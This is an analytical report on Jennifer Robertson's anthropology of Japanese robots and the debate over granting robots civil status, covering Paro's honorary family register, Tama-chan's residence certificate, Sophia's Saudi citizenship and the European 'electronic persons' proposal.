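# Jennifer Robertson's anthropology of Japanese robots and the debate on the moral and legal status of machines

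## Robertson's argument about robot rights and human rights in Japan

Jennifer Robertson is an anthropologist of Japan and professor emerita at the University of Michigan who has written since 2007 about the robots that Japanese laboratories and companies design for homes, hospitals and offices. Much of that work concerns gender and the family, but part of it bears on robot rights, the question of whether robots can or should hold moral or legal rights. While much of the literature asks what traits, such as self-awareness, a machine would need in order to hold rights, Robertson asks who grants civil status in Japan, to whom, and why a robot might get some before a person whose family has lived there for generations.

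Three publications matter most for this argument. "Robo sapiens japanicus: Humanoid Robots and the Posthuman Family" (2007) dealt with the robot as a member of the household. "Human Rights vs. Robot Rights: Forecasts from Japan" followed in 2014; both articles appeared in *Critical Asian Studies*. The 2014 article grew out of lectures that Robertson gave in Israel in 2013, and in the acknowledgments she promised a longer version as a chapter of her next book. The Conversation's profile *Jennifer Robertson* listed that book, *Robo sapiens japanicus: Robots, Gender, Family, and the Japanese Nation*, as forthcoming in fall 2017, but Robertson cites it as 2018. University of California Press lists seven chapters, the fifth of which is titled "Robot Rights vs. Human Rights", reversing the order in the 2014 article's title.

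### Moral status, legal personhood, citizenship

An entity has moral status if others owe it consideration for its own sake, whatever the law says. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights or duties in law. Citizenship is legal membership of a state, with the rights and duties that go with it. An entity can have some of these without the others. A Korean resident of Osaka who lacks Japanese citizenship still has moral status and legal personhood, while a company has legal personhood but is not usually thought to have moral status.

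Robertson's evidence concerns legal personhood and citizenship. It consists of registers, residence permits, court rulings and constitutional drafts, which cannot show that anyone owes a robot anything for its own sake. She comes closest to moral status in *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010), an essay for The American Interest, where she describes robots as living things in a Shinto universe whose vital forces (*kami*) run through trees, rocks, dolls and cars. But this describes how people in Japan see robots, and calling something alive doesn't settle whether one can wrong it.

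### The robot joins the household

As demographic background, Robertson's 2010 essay reports a birthrate of about 1.3 children per married woman, more than a fifth of the population over 65, and a 1995 estimate that Japan would need over 600,000 immigrants a year for fifty years to keep its labour force level. Japan's politicians did not want immigrants on that scale and preferred machines, a choice that Robertson calls automation over replacement migration and regards as an old habit. Speaking to Huang (2020), in *Jennifer Robertson on Roboticization in Japan*, she traced it to the decision after the war not to bring in guest workers, which led car factories to start using robots. She also points out that Japan's leaders could always have stopped disregarding women as a labour force instead.

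Prime Minister Abe Shinzō introduced Innovation 25 in February 2007 as the government's blueprint for the Japan of 2025, with, by Robertson's figure, $26 billion for robot technology over ten years. The planners illustrated it with a fictional family, the Inobes (from *inobēshon*, innovation). A married couple, their children and the grandparents live under one roof with a humanoid housekeeper and several robotic appliances. In *Looking Ahead by Going Back*, a 2018 essay for the Society for East Asian Anthropology, Robertson explains the reasoning behind the plan. If robots do the housework and look after the children and the old people, a woman will supposedly be more willing to marry, have more children and live with her in-laws, and she can keep her career by telecommuting. Métraux (2019), in a review of *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, quotes Robertson's view that "Renovation 25" would have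 been a more accurate title. Wenger (2021), in *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, notes that she calls the general pattern "retro-tech", meaning advanced technology in the service of traditionalism.

The household in question, the *ie*, need not consist only of blood relations. In a talk in Anchorage, reported in McCoy's *Research* (2016), Robertson compared it to a small corporation: a Japanese family may adopt an unrelated adult to manage it better, and a childless couple may adopt a younger couple to produce the next generation. Taking in a robot therefore seems less outlandish than it would elsewhere. There are precedents in cartoons too. In *Astro Boy*, Tezuka Osamu's comic about a robot boy, one of the robot laws requires a robot to call the human who made it "father".

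### The koseki, and who is in it

Being in a family's home does not give a robot legal standing. Robertson links household and state through the *koseki*, the family register. *The Robot Koseki* (Jones 2019), a law professor's proposal to register robots on a similar model, outlines how it works. Municipalities keep the registers and record people by family. Only Japanese nationals have a *koseki*. Nationality passes mainly by parentage, so anyone registered as the natural child of a Japanese parent must be Japanese. A foreign husband or wife appears only as a note in the Japanese spouse's entry.

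The register has also been used to exclude people from Japanese nationality. While Japan ruled Korea as a colony, from 1910 to 1945, Koreans were Japanese subjects with separate Korean registers. When the peace treaty took effect in 1952, the Ministry of Justice declared that everyone in a Korean or Taiwanese register had ceased to be Japanese. The rule was based on registration rather than ethnicity, so, as Jones notes, ethnic Japanese who had married into Korean families lost their nationality, while Koreans who had married into Japanese families kept it.

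Robertson has Zainichi Koreans most in mind, the colonial-era migrants and conscripts and their descendants. In the notes to the 2014 article she puts their number at around 900,000, which makes them the country's largest ethnic minority, and says that a third of them have become naturalised citizens. This contradicts McCoy's report of the 2016 talk, according to which the foreign-born cannot become citizens at all. They can naturalise, but Jones explains that they must give up every other nationality. The young Korean husband whom Robertson used as her example in Anchorage, listed only as an addendum in his wife's family register (koseki), could therefore get a koseki of his own, but only by meeting this requirement, which is a hard thing to ask of someone born in Japan to parents born in Japan.

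### The argument in steps

What follows is a reconstruction; the numbering and the joins are not Robertson's.

1. Robots are complex and expensive, so their makers depend on state and corporate money, and the machines come out embodying the priorities of whoever paid.
2. The Japanese state wants to shore up a traditional household, and it pictures robots as members of that household.
3. The household is also where Japan records who is Japanese. Possession of a koseki proves citizenship.
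4. Some roboticists and politicians favour citizenship for robots, and in 2010 a therapy robot, the seal Paro, received what Robertson describes as a koseki, with its inventor as "father".
5. The same state has a poor record on the rights of ethnic minorities and of foreign residents who have lived and worked in Japan for generations.
6. Robots may therefore acquire civil status ahead of flesh-and-blood humans, and an idea of who belongs to the Japanese family and nation, rather than any fact about the machine's mind, will have decided the order.

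The argument is weakest between steps 2 and 3, where "household" changes its meaning. In step 2 it means a social unit, which can include anyone or anything, but in step 3 it means an entry in a government register. Jones states that this register, the koseki, can reflect only the family relationships the Civil Code provides for, such as marriage, birth and adoption, all of which are between human beings. Robertson overlooks this difference in a note to the 2014 article, where she remarks that in theory nothing prevents an intelligent humanoid from becoming a "househead". That may be true of family life, but the reforms of the postwar occupation abolished the powerful legal office of household head, which had authority over marriages and property.

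Robertson has one good piece of evidence that Japanese conservatives would like to bring the two meanings closer. The Liberal Democratic Party, in power for most of the period since the 1950s, published a draft constitution that treats human rights as something "entitled by the State" and the household as the "natural and basic unit of society". If rights come from the state, and the state is made up of households, then belonging to a household matters a great deal. The constitution is still a draft, however, and does not grant citizenship to robots.

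### Two claims that are easy to run together

Robertson's argument could mean that granting status to a machine reveals whom the state treats as belonging, or that such grants make it harder for people to win status themselves. Her text supports the first reading. In the 2014 abstract, she writes of robots acquiring civil status "ahead of" humans, which is a statement about sequence, and says that this possibility raises questions about the nature of citizenship. She does not name anyone in the abstract or the notes who lost a claim, or waited longer for one, because a robot had received a certificate.

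The history she cites is evidence against any such effect. Koreans in Japan lost their Japanese nationality in 1952, half a century before household humanoids were marketed. The notes also cite a 2014 Supreme Court ruling, likewise unrelated to robots, that foreign residents have no right to welfare benefits.

Some of Robertson's readers still lean towards the stronger claim that robots harm human claims to rights. In a review of *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* for the Japan Society, Shibe and Tebble write that the fifth chapter describes membership rules that grant robots more civil rights than actual humans. They add that talk of robots diverts attention from the xenophobia in those rules. Such a diversion would harm human claims, but establishing it would require evidence that attention had shifted, such as a stalled reform or a story dropped by a newspaper. The review offers no such evidence.

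A better argument for the stronger claim doesn't depend on certificates. If a government funds care robots *in order to* avoid admitting foreign carers, the people it doesn't admit never get the chance to claim anything. That would harm them, but the harm would come from using robots to replace workers, and it would be the same if the robots had no legal status. Whether Japan has made this trade is a question about migration figures, and I'll conclude no more than the figures below support.

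### What the overselling does to the forecast

Robertson is a sharp critic of robot publicity. She told White, an anthropologist who interviewed her about the book, that most robots for non-military consumers are one-off prototypes, and that makers heavily edit and speed up their videos. Her example was Jibo, an American "family robot" that raised nearly $4 million from the public before the company folded. She told Huang that real-world robots are "rather clunky", and that the household robots people in Japan actually use are vacuum cleaners, toilets, bathtubs and rice cookers.

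Robertson was less cautious in the 2010 essay. She repeated a forecast that each Japanese household would probably own at least one robot by 2016, and wrote that most Japanese seemed to have no qualms about a posthuman future. By 2018 she was warning against the stereotype of a gadget-obsessed nation and calling Paro's koseki "gimmicky".

The warning weakens any forecast in which robots earn citizenship by taking a citizen's part in daily life, but it barely affects the point about belonging. A toy seal only has to be cute for an official to give it a certificate, and the less the robot can do, the clearer it is that the gesture is about the people making it. The judgment "clunky" is also likely to become outdated soon. Sandoval (2026), in *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, describes Neo, a US$20,000 household humanoid that the company 1X presents as ready for consumers, although an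 employee in a virtual reality helmet has to take over for tricky tasks.

### Borthwick's objections

Felix Borthwick's (2020) review of *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, written while he was a doctoral student at the University of Tokyo, is the most searching for the purposes of this report. He finds sustained fieldwork only in Robertson's trial of a robotic exoskeleton and her visit to Wabot House, a prototype "robot city". Much of the rest analyses media texts, and he is not surprised that texts, especially government ones, reflect dominant ideologies. He also objects that the book repeatedly presents Abe as the embodiment of state authority, which simplifies Japanese politics. Shibe and Tebble admire the book, but they similarly wanted it to cover actors beyond the government and to generalise less about "the Japanese".

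No direct reply from Robertson is known. Huang's interview took place a few months after Borthwick's review but does not mention it. In the conversation with White, she says she starts at the top, with the state and corporations, because robots cost so much that their money is crucial to development. She also defends her method as a kind of montage that connects material from decades of ethnographic, historical and visual research. This explains the book's form but does not make up for the missing fieldwork.

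Government plans and registers are good evidence of whom a state treats as belonging, but we can learn little from them about what people think of the robot or the foreign nurse in their own home.

In *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, a Stanford master's thesis, Gray (2026) cites Robertson's book as a valuable critique but argues that the literature around it has treated roboticists' talk of culture as something to take apart, though it is also a commitment that people act on. Her main case is Robot Friendly, a grassroots scheme that since 2020 has given shops and cafés a blue sticker to show that customers may bring in their robots. Its founder has lived with the humanoid Pepper since 2014. Its ambassador, a pensioner in Tokyo, told Gray that he could not imagine life without his companion robot. These owners treat robots as family members, much as Robertson described, but they do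 so on their own initiative rather than the government's. The scheme does not give robots legal personhood or citizenship.

### Robots or migrants?

Robertson's contrast between welcome robots and unwelcome foreigners rests partly on opinion surveys. In the 2010 essay she cites data from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry indicating that elderly Japanese preferred their own children as carers, then robots, then foreigners. Her footnote cites an article in *The Economist*, a book on humanoids and a chapter on trade agreements rather than the survey itself, so the wording of the question and the sample size are unclear. McCoy adds from the 2016 talk that more than 80 per cent of older people would like a robot carer, but this figure doesn't measure attitudes to foreigners. If most such robots were prototypes, as Robertson insists, the respondents were comparing a human carer with a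 machine they had probably never encountered.

Broader surveys do not make Japan look exceptional either. *Robots Instead of Immigrants* draws on international comparisons in which the public leans against immigration across the developed world, and Japan is not the most opposed country. No later poll has been found in which older Japanese people were given the same choice between a robot and a foreign carer.

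Japan continued to build robots after Robertson's article appeared, but it also let in many more foreign workers. The labour ministry counted roughly 790,000 in October 2014, about when the article was published, and about 2.3 million ten years later. Robertson wrote in 2014 that a gruelling language exam made it "virtually impossible" for foreign nurses and carers to qualify, but in 2017 the number of foreign carers who passed the certification exam doubled.

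Robots have not replaced human carers. Anthropology News reports James Wright's study of the robot Pepper in a Japanese care home, where human staff had to operate it. The worry there is that such machines will leave migrants doing care work that requires less skill. The same article mentions ethnographers' concern that official enthusiasm for care robots gives the machines more rights than prospective carers from Southeast Asia.

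Robertson's account has held up poorly as a forecast that Japan would choose automation instead of immigration. Her point about membership has held up better, because a work permit does not entitle a foreigner to a koseki, or family register. A carer from Manila may work in a Japanese nursing home for years and, if she marries a Japanese colleague, still appear in the register only as a note beside his name.

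## The family register of the robot seal Paro

Robertson contrasts that carer with Paro, a plush therapy robot shaped like a baby harp seal. Takanori Shibata of AIST, a Japanese public research institute, has been developing it since 1993. Paro bats its eyelashes and murmurs when someone strokes it, and hospitals and nursing homes use it much like a therapy animal, to calm people with dementia or comfort cancer patients. In *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot*, Shibata counts 4,000 of them in more than 30 countries. According to Robertson, Paro has had a Japanese family register since November 2010.

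### Who issued it, and what could it do?

McCoy's report of Robertson's 2016 talk in Anchorage gives the fullest description. According to the report, "the government" granted Paro a koseki, declared Shibata its legal father and put its date of birth at 7 November 2010. Robertson told the audience that Paro was entitled to a koseki because it had a Japanese father, "confirming that robots have an avenue to citizenship". Shibata was the conference's other keynote speaker. McCoy reports his remarks on dementia and palliative care, but none about being Paro's legal father.

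The birth date, 7 November 2010, looks like a mistake, because the US Food and Drug Administration had already certified Paro as a medical device in 2009. That date is more plausibly the day someone handed over the document.

The phrase "the government" is also vague. Municipalities keep family registers, so the issuer was probably a town hall. The most likely candidate is Nanto, in Toyama prefecture, where Paro has its headquarters according to *PARO for Emotional Support* (2019), a leaflet from Japan's space agency, JAXA. No record from Nanto is available to confirm that it issued the register, nor is a copy of the register or any statement of its legal effect.

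The law as Jones describes it makes it very hard to believe that Paro has a working koseki. The unit of registration is a married couple and their children, so a real child of Shibata's would normally have been added to the family's existing register instead of receiving a separate one. Registrars have also rejected registrations of human babies over much smaller problems. One office refused to register a boy under the name Akuma ("Devil"). In 2013 the Supreme Court sided with another office that had rejected a birth report because the parents would not tick the box showing whether they were married.

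Paro's koseki document was almost certainly honorary. A genuine entry would have had legal consequences, because parents and children owe each other support under the Civil Code and children can inherit. Nobody has suggested that Shibata owes Paro support. A koseki extract also identifies one particular person, whereas Paro is a product line with several thousand copies sold.

If so, the 2016 inference fails. A koseki proves citizenship only because an official has first checked who the parents are, and Paro had no parents to check. Writing "father" on an honorary document has about as much legal force as the fictional rule in *Astro Boy* that a robot must call its maker "father". Japanese politicians could, however, make almost anyone a citizen. Turning Japanese's *Can one get honorary citizenship or special residency registration in Japan?*, a blog post on naturalisation, describes a clause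 in the nationality law that lets the government grant nationality with the approval of both houses of parliament. Modern Japan has never used it.

Robertson had softened the point by July 2018. In an essay for the Society for East Asian Anthropology, she called Paro's koseki "gimmicky", though a few lines earlier she still described a koseki as irrefutable proof of citizenship. She now argued that what matters in human-robot coexistence is the manner of the bond, which the traditional household shapes, and not the difference in species. Paro's koseki offers some support for this even without legal effect, since someone who wanted to honour a robot chose a family register over a medal or a plaque. But this one document can't show whether the choice expressed a deep idea about kinship or was just publicity.

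The official decisions that changed what people could do with Paro came from medical regulators. Shibata (2022), in a Japanese summary of a planned trial with cancer patients, writes that American insurers reimburse treatment with Paro and that the European Union gave it medical-device status in 2020. In Japan, he was still seeking approval for it as a biofeedback device, twelve years after it became an honorary member of a Japanese family.

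### Tama-chan's certificate

Local governments in Japan had been handing out documents like this for years. The usual form is the special residence certificate (*tokubetsu jūminhyō*), an honorary version of the residence certificate (*jūminhyō*) that municipalities issue to their residents. Cities give these to animals, cartoon characters and machines. Turning Japanese describes the certificates as novelties from the public relations department, which visitors can buy as souvenirs for 300 or 400 yen.

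An earlier registration anticipated Paro's quite closely by giving a fictional robot a birthday and putting an inventor at the head of its family. In March 2003, seven years before Paro's registration, Tezuka Osamu's studio announced that the city of Niiza, near Tokyo, would register Astro Boy as a resident on 7 April, the robot's date of birth in the comic. The address was the studio's, and the head of household was Professor Ochanomizu, whom the announcement called the inventor.

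Robertson knew of the practice. In the notes to her 2014 article, she refers readers to the Japanese Wikipedia entry on special residence certificates and then to a 2008 article by David Chapman, a historian of Japanese registration, about a living seal called Tama-chan.

The seal Tama-chan appeared in the Tama River in August 2002 and then moved to the Katabira River in Yokohama. In February 2003 the city's Nishi Ward registered the seal as a resident. The Japan Times reported that kindergarten pupils filed the application as the seal's proxies. Officials entered the name as Tamao Nishi, the sex as male, the address as the river bank and the place of family registration as the Bering Sea. The ward explained that the card differed from authentic ones and that it did not count the seal in its population. Fans in Asaka reported seeing Tama-chan in their river too, but the city declined to issue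 a certificate because it could not confirm that this was the same seal.

Later that month foreign residents and their supporters demonstrated in the ward, some in seal costumes and others with whiskers painted on their faces. The Japan Times reported about 20 demonstrators. They wanted residence cards for long-term foreign residents, who had more trouble than Japanese people applying for a driving licence or a housing loan.

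Foreign residents could not get an ordinary *jūminhyō*. Crandall (2003), in *Additional information on "Tama-Chan" and "Juuminhyou" Issue*, recounts asking why at the city hall in Saga, where he wrote for the local newspaper. The official explained that municipalities issued the certificate on the basis of the koseki, so foreigners, who had no koseki, received a certificate of alien registration instead. Crandall answered that a residence certificate has nothing to do with nationality, and that an office could simply enter a foreigner's home country in the space for the permanent domicile. Nishi Ward had done much the same for the seal Tama-chan when it wrote "Bering Sea".

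The gap caused trouble in families. *No More 'Aliens'* (Chapman 2011) opens with a Chinese mother whose children's school would not accept her as their "real" mother because she was missing from the family's papers. A remarried American widower found that his daughter was officially the head of the household before she was old enough for school. A Korean woman born in Japan had to show a landlord her marriage certificate to prove that she and her husband were not "living in sin".

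The seal's special certificate gave it no rights, and Turning Japanese notes that foreigners can receive special certificates too. The demonstrators wanted a certificate with legal effect, which the seal did not have either. Much of the protest's humour depended on the idea that the seal had more rights than foreigners. Their stronger complaint was that the ward had accommodated the many residents who said a stray animal was "more or less like a fellow ward resident", while the law kept taxpaying foreign residents on a separate list.

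The ward's head, Kimizuka Michinosuke, replied to the complaint on 31 March 2003 in a letter that the campaigner Arudou Debito translated and posted alongside Crandall's column. Kimizuka wrote that Tama-chan was a mascot for cleaning up the river and that the certificate did not come under the residency law. He said that the law did not apply to foreigners and that a ward could not change it, but that the system "may be a big problem for our country in future". He added that Yokohama no longer required its full-time officials to be Japanese citizens, and that the city assembly had passed an opinion in favour of letting foreign residents vote in local elections.

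### What changed in July 2012

Parliament eventually changed the law, and on 9 July 2012 Japan abolished alien registration and opened the *jūminhyō* to most foreigners living there for more than three months. A Japanese husband, a foreign wife and their children could now appear on the same document. The maximum period of stay before renewal also rose from three years to five.

Chapman welcomes the reform but thinks it did not go far enough, because it left the koseki unchanged. A school or landlord who insists on seeing a koseki can still mistake a foreign parent for a stranger, and foreign residents must still carry a card and face a penalty if they can't produce it. Japan still lists many descendants of colonial subjects as North or South Korean although they have no birth certificate, and some learn only when they apply for a passport that they are in effect stateless.

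How much this matters depends on how important the koseki still is. Jones considers it less important than it used to be, because more and more rules refer to the residence register instead. On that view, the 2012 reform opened the more useful of the two registers to foreigners. When Robertson's article came out two years later, the contrast between the seal and foreigners still held for the koseki but no longer for the residence register.

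The reform also changes how to interpret the case of Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot to which the Tokyo ward of Shibuya gave residence status in November 2017. The status cannot have given the chatbot a resident's legal rights, because a ward registers only Japanese nationals and foreigners with permission to stay. By then, a foreigner living in Shibuya could obtain a real residence certificate, so foreigners gained legal recognition as residents before robots, the opposite of the order that Robertson feared.

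### A koseki for finding someone to sue

Jones also wants to put robots in a koseki, but his reasons are almost entirely different from Robertson's. Lawyers cannot agree on what a robot is, so he proposes defining a Robot, with a capital R, as anything entered in the register. If only one of two identical machines were registered, only that one would be a Robot, and lawmakers could attach benefits to that status. For example, the owner of a registered machine might be liable only for negligence, while the owner of an unregistered one would be liable for any harm it did.

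Each entry would include an identification number and technical details, perhaps with a remote kill switch and a "black box" recorder. It would also name the robot's maker, programmer, owner and possibly its user. Jones suggests that courts treat robots as "perpetual children", whose parents are responsible for the damage they do. An owner who sold a robot without recording the sale would stay responsible for it. Jones is unsure whether companies should be allowed to fill these roles, because they are so good at limiting their liability.

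Being named as Paro's father was a compliment to Shibata, but in Jones's register a robot's father would be the person an accident victim could sue.

Jones says explicitly that he is not recommending the koseki for human beings. He calls its foundations discriminatory, but he wants to borrow that discrimination for robots because a good robot register should, in his view, favour machines that meet its standards over those that don't. He finds a possible model for overlapping robot registers in the separate family registers of colonial Korea, though he says such a system would be deplorable for people today. Robertson criticises the Japanese state for such exclusions, but Jones considers them useful in a system that contains no people.

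He is dismissive of robot rights. In a footnote he describes questions about robots' personhood and freedom of speech as largely speculative, and remarks that registration might one day be a first step towards "adulthood" for a sentient machine. He writes that this will remain science fiction for the foreseeable future, and adds "(hopefully)". His scheme would not need the state's involvement, since an industry consortium could run the register.

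Jones's 2018 conference draft cites Chapman's work on the koseki and David Gunkel and Kate Darling on robots, but it mentions neither Robertson nor Paro. Jones seems to have come to the koseki independently, as a specialist in Japanese family law. In *Robots and Rights*, a survey of legal philosophy and ethics, Schröder discusses Jones's proposal under the heading of robotic identity and soft-law regulation. The proposal is a useful check on Robertson because under it a robot, like a car, would be registered without becoming a member of the Japanese nation.

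### Belonging, or obstruction?

Tama-chan is much better evidence than Paro for Robertson's claim that such grants show whom the state treats as belonging. People in Nishi Ward could easily imagine the seal as a fellow resident, and their officials went along with it, but the ward explained in writing why the law left foreigners out only after protesters wearing whiskers made it do so. "The state" is too broad a term here, though, because national law excluded the foreigners, while the city that honoured the seal was opening its own jobs to them and supporting their right to vote. The certificate showed that officials had overlooked the foreigners' exclusion even though they were, if anything, on the protesters' side.

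These cases don't support the stronger claim that honours for machines or animals make it harder for people to win status themselves, and Tama-chan's case points the other way. Foreigners don't seem to have lost anything from the seal's certificate, which gave the campaigners a joke that newspapers wanted to print. Arudou counted the protest among the most successful awareness-raising campaigns he had taken part in. Nine years later, foreigners had their *jūminhyō*. Chapman mentions the protest and the reform together but doesn't show that one led to the other, and the administrative mess of keeping mixed families on separate lists probably influenced legislators more than a few people in seal costumes did.

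## Sophia's Saudi citizenship and the European proposal for electronic persons

On 25 October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with a woman's face, built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Japanese town halls had never used the word "citizenship" for their honorary certificates. The announcement came at the Future Investment Initiative in Riyadh. CGTN's *In a first, Sophia the humanoid robot gets Saudi citizenship* (2017) reports that the kingdom's Public Investment Fund hosted the event to promote the Vision 2030 plan for the economy. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Sophia on stage and told it about its new status. The robot replied that it was "very honored and proud", and a government press office posted the news on Twitter. Even Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Grants First Ever Citizenship to a Robot*, a friendly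 report in a Saudi-owned newspaper, describes the grant as a "symbolic display" for Neom, the crown prince's planned futuristic city.

Sophia was probably following a script. Riccio, a former creative director of the company, writes in *Sophia Robot* (2021) that its staff scripted about 90 per cent of the robot's early events. In chatbot mode, the robot sent what it heard to Google's servers, got back a line of unpunctuated text and picked a reply by keyword. During the wait, prepared head and face movements made it look as if it were thinking. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Citizen Sophia and Legal Status* (2017) quotes Ben Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, as admitting that Sophia could not understand the world nearly as well as a human would ordinarily have to for citizenship.

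### Was it citizenship?

No legal act seems to have followed the grant of citizenship to Sophia. The Culture and Information Ministry confirmed the grant, but DW got no answer when it asked what benefits came with it (*Saudi Arabia grants robot citizenship*). The kingdom naturalised a group of foreign doctors and scholars by royal order in 2021, but no such order for Sophia has come to light.

Fernandes (2020), in *Robot citizenship and women's rights*, a master's thesis from Lisbon, checked the grant against Saudi nationality law. To become a citizen, a foreigner must apply, be of age, hold permanent residence, have lived in the kingdom for ten years and speak Arabic. Sophia met none of these conditions, and nobody had applied on its behalf. David Hanson, the company's founder, told Fernandes that he learned of the citizenship from the news a day later and discussed with his marketing chief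 whether to turn it down. He said this in 2019, when the grant had become an embarrassment, so he had some reason to distance himself from it. Goertzel told her that the whole thing was "not very deeply thought out" and that Saudi citizenship means whatever the country's leaders decide it means.

In *What Exactly Does It Mean to Give a Robot Citizenship?*, Weaver (2017), a lawyer, took the announcement literally. He reasoned that a citizen of one country is presumably a legal person everywhere, and that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives "everyone" rights to fair pay, property and freedom of movement. Hanson Robotics would then owe Sophia wages and would have to let it go on holiday. He doubted that either would happen, and no international court could order it. The argument also depends on "everyone" including robots. Ravina Shamdasani, a spokesperson for the UN's human rights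 office, pointed out in Discover's *Do Robots Deserve Human Rights?* that the Declaration begins with "all human beings". On her reading, a state could make a robot a citizen without giving it any human rights.

### The women and the migrants

Within hours, Saudis were asking on Twitter why Sophia had no male guardian and no headscarf. The bare head also had a practical explanation. Riccio writes that holes in Sophia's transparent skull let out heat, and that the robot can wear a wig or clothes only briefly before it risks shutting down.

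Critics usually complained that Sophia had more rights than Saudi women. Fernandes tested this claim and concluded that the robot had "more liberties rather than more rights". The government had never named a right that Sophia held, so Fernandes assumed the robot had none. It was, however, free from rules that the state enforced against women. Even "liberties" may overstate Sophia's position, because guardianship law doesn't apply to machines or any other objects.

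A Saudi mother, Hadeel Shaikh, made a better objection. Her four-year-old daughter had no Saudi citizenship because the girl's father was Lebanese, and a Saudi woman married to a foreigner could not pass on her own. WGBH's *Saudi Arabia Has a New Citizen* (2017) reports that she told Reuters the robot's citizenship "hit a sore spot". Her complaint doesn't depend on Sophia having any enforceable rights, because the state had denied her daughter citizenship under a strict rule of descent and then waived its citizenship rules for a machine to please an audience of investors. The journalist Murtaza Hussain made a similar point about migrant workers, whom the *kafala* system ties to an employer as sponsor. *Saudi Arabia grants citizenship to a robot for the first time ever* quotes his remark that the robot had become a citizen before they had.

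This is very close to Robertson's warning about Japan three years earlier, though she seems not to have commented on Sophia. Her book was due out the same autumn as the Riyadh conference, so she had little chance to include the conference in it.

Fernandes seems to be the only writer on Sophia who cites Robertson. She draws three parallels between Japan and Saudi Arabia from Robertson's 2014 article: both states are unwelcoming to foreigners, both see technology as the way to national renewal, and both have leaders who imagine a society full of robots. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out the household, the most distinctive part of Robertson's argument. In Japan, even the robot seal Paro had an honorary "father". Saudi nationality passes largely through fathers, but the state did not name one for Sophia. Nor did anyone propose Sophia as a substitute for immigrants, on whose labour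 the kingdom depends. Robertson's account therefore fits the order in which the state granted membership, but it doesn't explain why this state chose a robot, which the wish to attract investors explains well enough.

Pedro Neves Marques comes closest to Robertson's conclusion, with no known influence from her. In an essay for The Baffler, Marques argues that the danger of robots like Sophia is less that they will destroy humanity than that they will get rights denied to the migrants who build Saudi skyscrapers. e-flux introduces the essay in *Will Robots Be Granted Rights That Migrants and Indigenous People Are Denied?*

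### Benedikter and Calo

For Robertson, granting a robot citizenship mainly shows whom a state treats as belonging. The political scientist Roland Benedikter went further and argued that it does damage. His essay *Citizen Robot* opened a 2018 debate in *Cato Unbound*, the online journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. He argued that open societies rest on humans using machines. In his view, citizenship brings personhood and dignity, so a state that makes a machine a citizen in principle makes it equal to humans before the law. This weakens the primacy of human rights, even if the state meant the grant only as advertising.

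Benedikter argued that a democracy has to care who becomes a citizen because each new citizen adds a vote. In an autocracy, a few people rule however many citizens there are, so they can grant citizenship without risking their power. He feared that democracies would then have to respond to the precedent, and he called for new research institutes and international rules on the status of robots.

Ryan Calo, an American law professor, replied in Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots*. He agreed that pretending a puppet is a citizen is dangerous, but he thought Benedikter's remedy would make things worse. If the West responded to Saudi Arabia by debating robot rights, it would spend effort on puppets while algorithms were already making decisions about people's liberty. Calo advised his readers to "note the ugly irony and move on". He also illustrated how badly robots fit human law with the example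 of an artificial intelligence that claims both the right to procreate and the right to vote. It could procreate by copying itself instantly, any number of times, and each copy would claim a vote.

Calo supported his case with an estimate that machines were at least a century from matching all of human cognition. That estimate now looks much less plausible, but his argument about priorities doesn't depend on it, because software already makes decisions about bail or benefits that affect people.

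Neither of them mentions Robertson, and her Japanese cases count against part of Benedikter's explanation. He says autocrats grant robots citizenship because their countries lack a tradition of thinking about human dignity. Yet Japan is a democracy, and its officials had been registering seals, cartoon characters and robots for years.

### Has the grant harmed anyone?

Benedikter describes a danger without identifying anyone who has suffered from it, but an opinion piece in Quartz suggests how harm might come about. Because Sophia is called a citizen but not treated as one, people may get used to the idea that they can ignore a fellow citizen. A psychologist could test this, though no one seems to have run the experiment. One group of volunteers would read about the robot citizen and another about something else, and both would then say how much a stateless child's claim to citizenship matters.

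In the same Discover article, the roboticist Madeline Gannon called talk of robot rights in Saudi Arabia a distraction from human rights. Fernandes found some evidence against this. She collected 21 articles about Sophia's citizenship in several languages, and all but two mentioned the restrictions on Saudi women. The articles she gathered about Saudi women's rights never mentioned Sophia, even those from the weeks around the announcement. So Sophia's citizenship led journalists to write about Saudi women, and separate reporting on women's rights continued. The sample is small and she chose it herself, but if the robot had distracted journalists from women's rights, the articles should show some sign of it.

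The record of reform doesn't suggest harm either. In September 2017, a month before the conference, the king announced that women would be allowed to drive, and they began driving in June 2018. Saudi Arabia also adopted an anti-harassment law in 2018. In *Saudi Arabia grants citizenship to a robot*, Symons quotes the Saudi feminist Moudi Aljohani wondering whether Sophia could leave the country without a guardian's permission. In 2019 women over 21 gained the right to get a passport and travel without a guardian's consent.

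Hanson suggested to Fernandes that perhaps the crown prince found it easier to raise the subject of progressive rights with a robot than with people. The timing offers little support for this, and there is little sign that Sophia affected either reform or repression. Women had already voted in municipal elections in 2015, and Vision 2030 had promised in 2016 to give them a larger share of jobs. The government also began arresting prominent campaigners for women's right to drive in May 2018, weeks before it lifted the ban, and its 2022 personal status law still requires a male guardian to conclude a woman's marriage.

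### A robot that pays damages

Benedikter and the Quartz writer both saw Sophia's citizenship and the European Parliament's proposal for "electronic persons" as part of the same trend, and the Quartz writer also included the Tokyo chatbot Shibuya Mirai. The European proposal, however, arose from concern about accidents involving robots.

If a warehouse robot that has kept learning since it left the factory injures a worker, the worker may have to prove that the robot was defective or that somebody was careless to win compensation. The maker can argue that the robot had no defect when sold and learned the dangerous behavior later. The owner can argue that nobody could have foreseen it, and if both are right, the worker may get nothing.

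Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, took up this problem in a draft report of May 2016. The draft appeared shortly before the Brexit referendum, and according to *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?* (2017), British tabloids seized on it as proof that the EU was absurd. The legal affairs committee backed the text by 17 votes to 2 in January 2017, and the full Parliament adopted it on 16 February.

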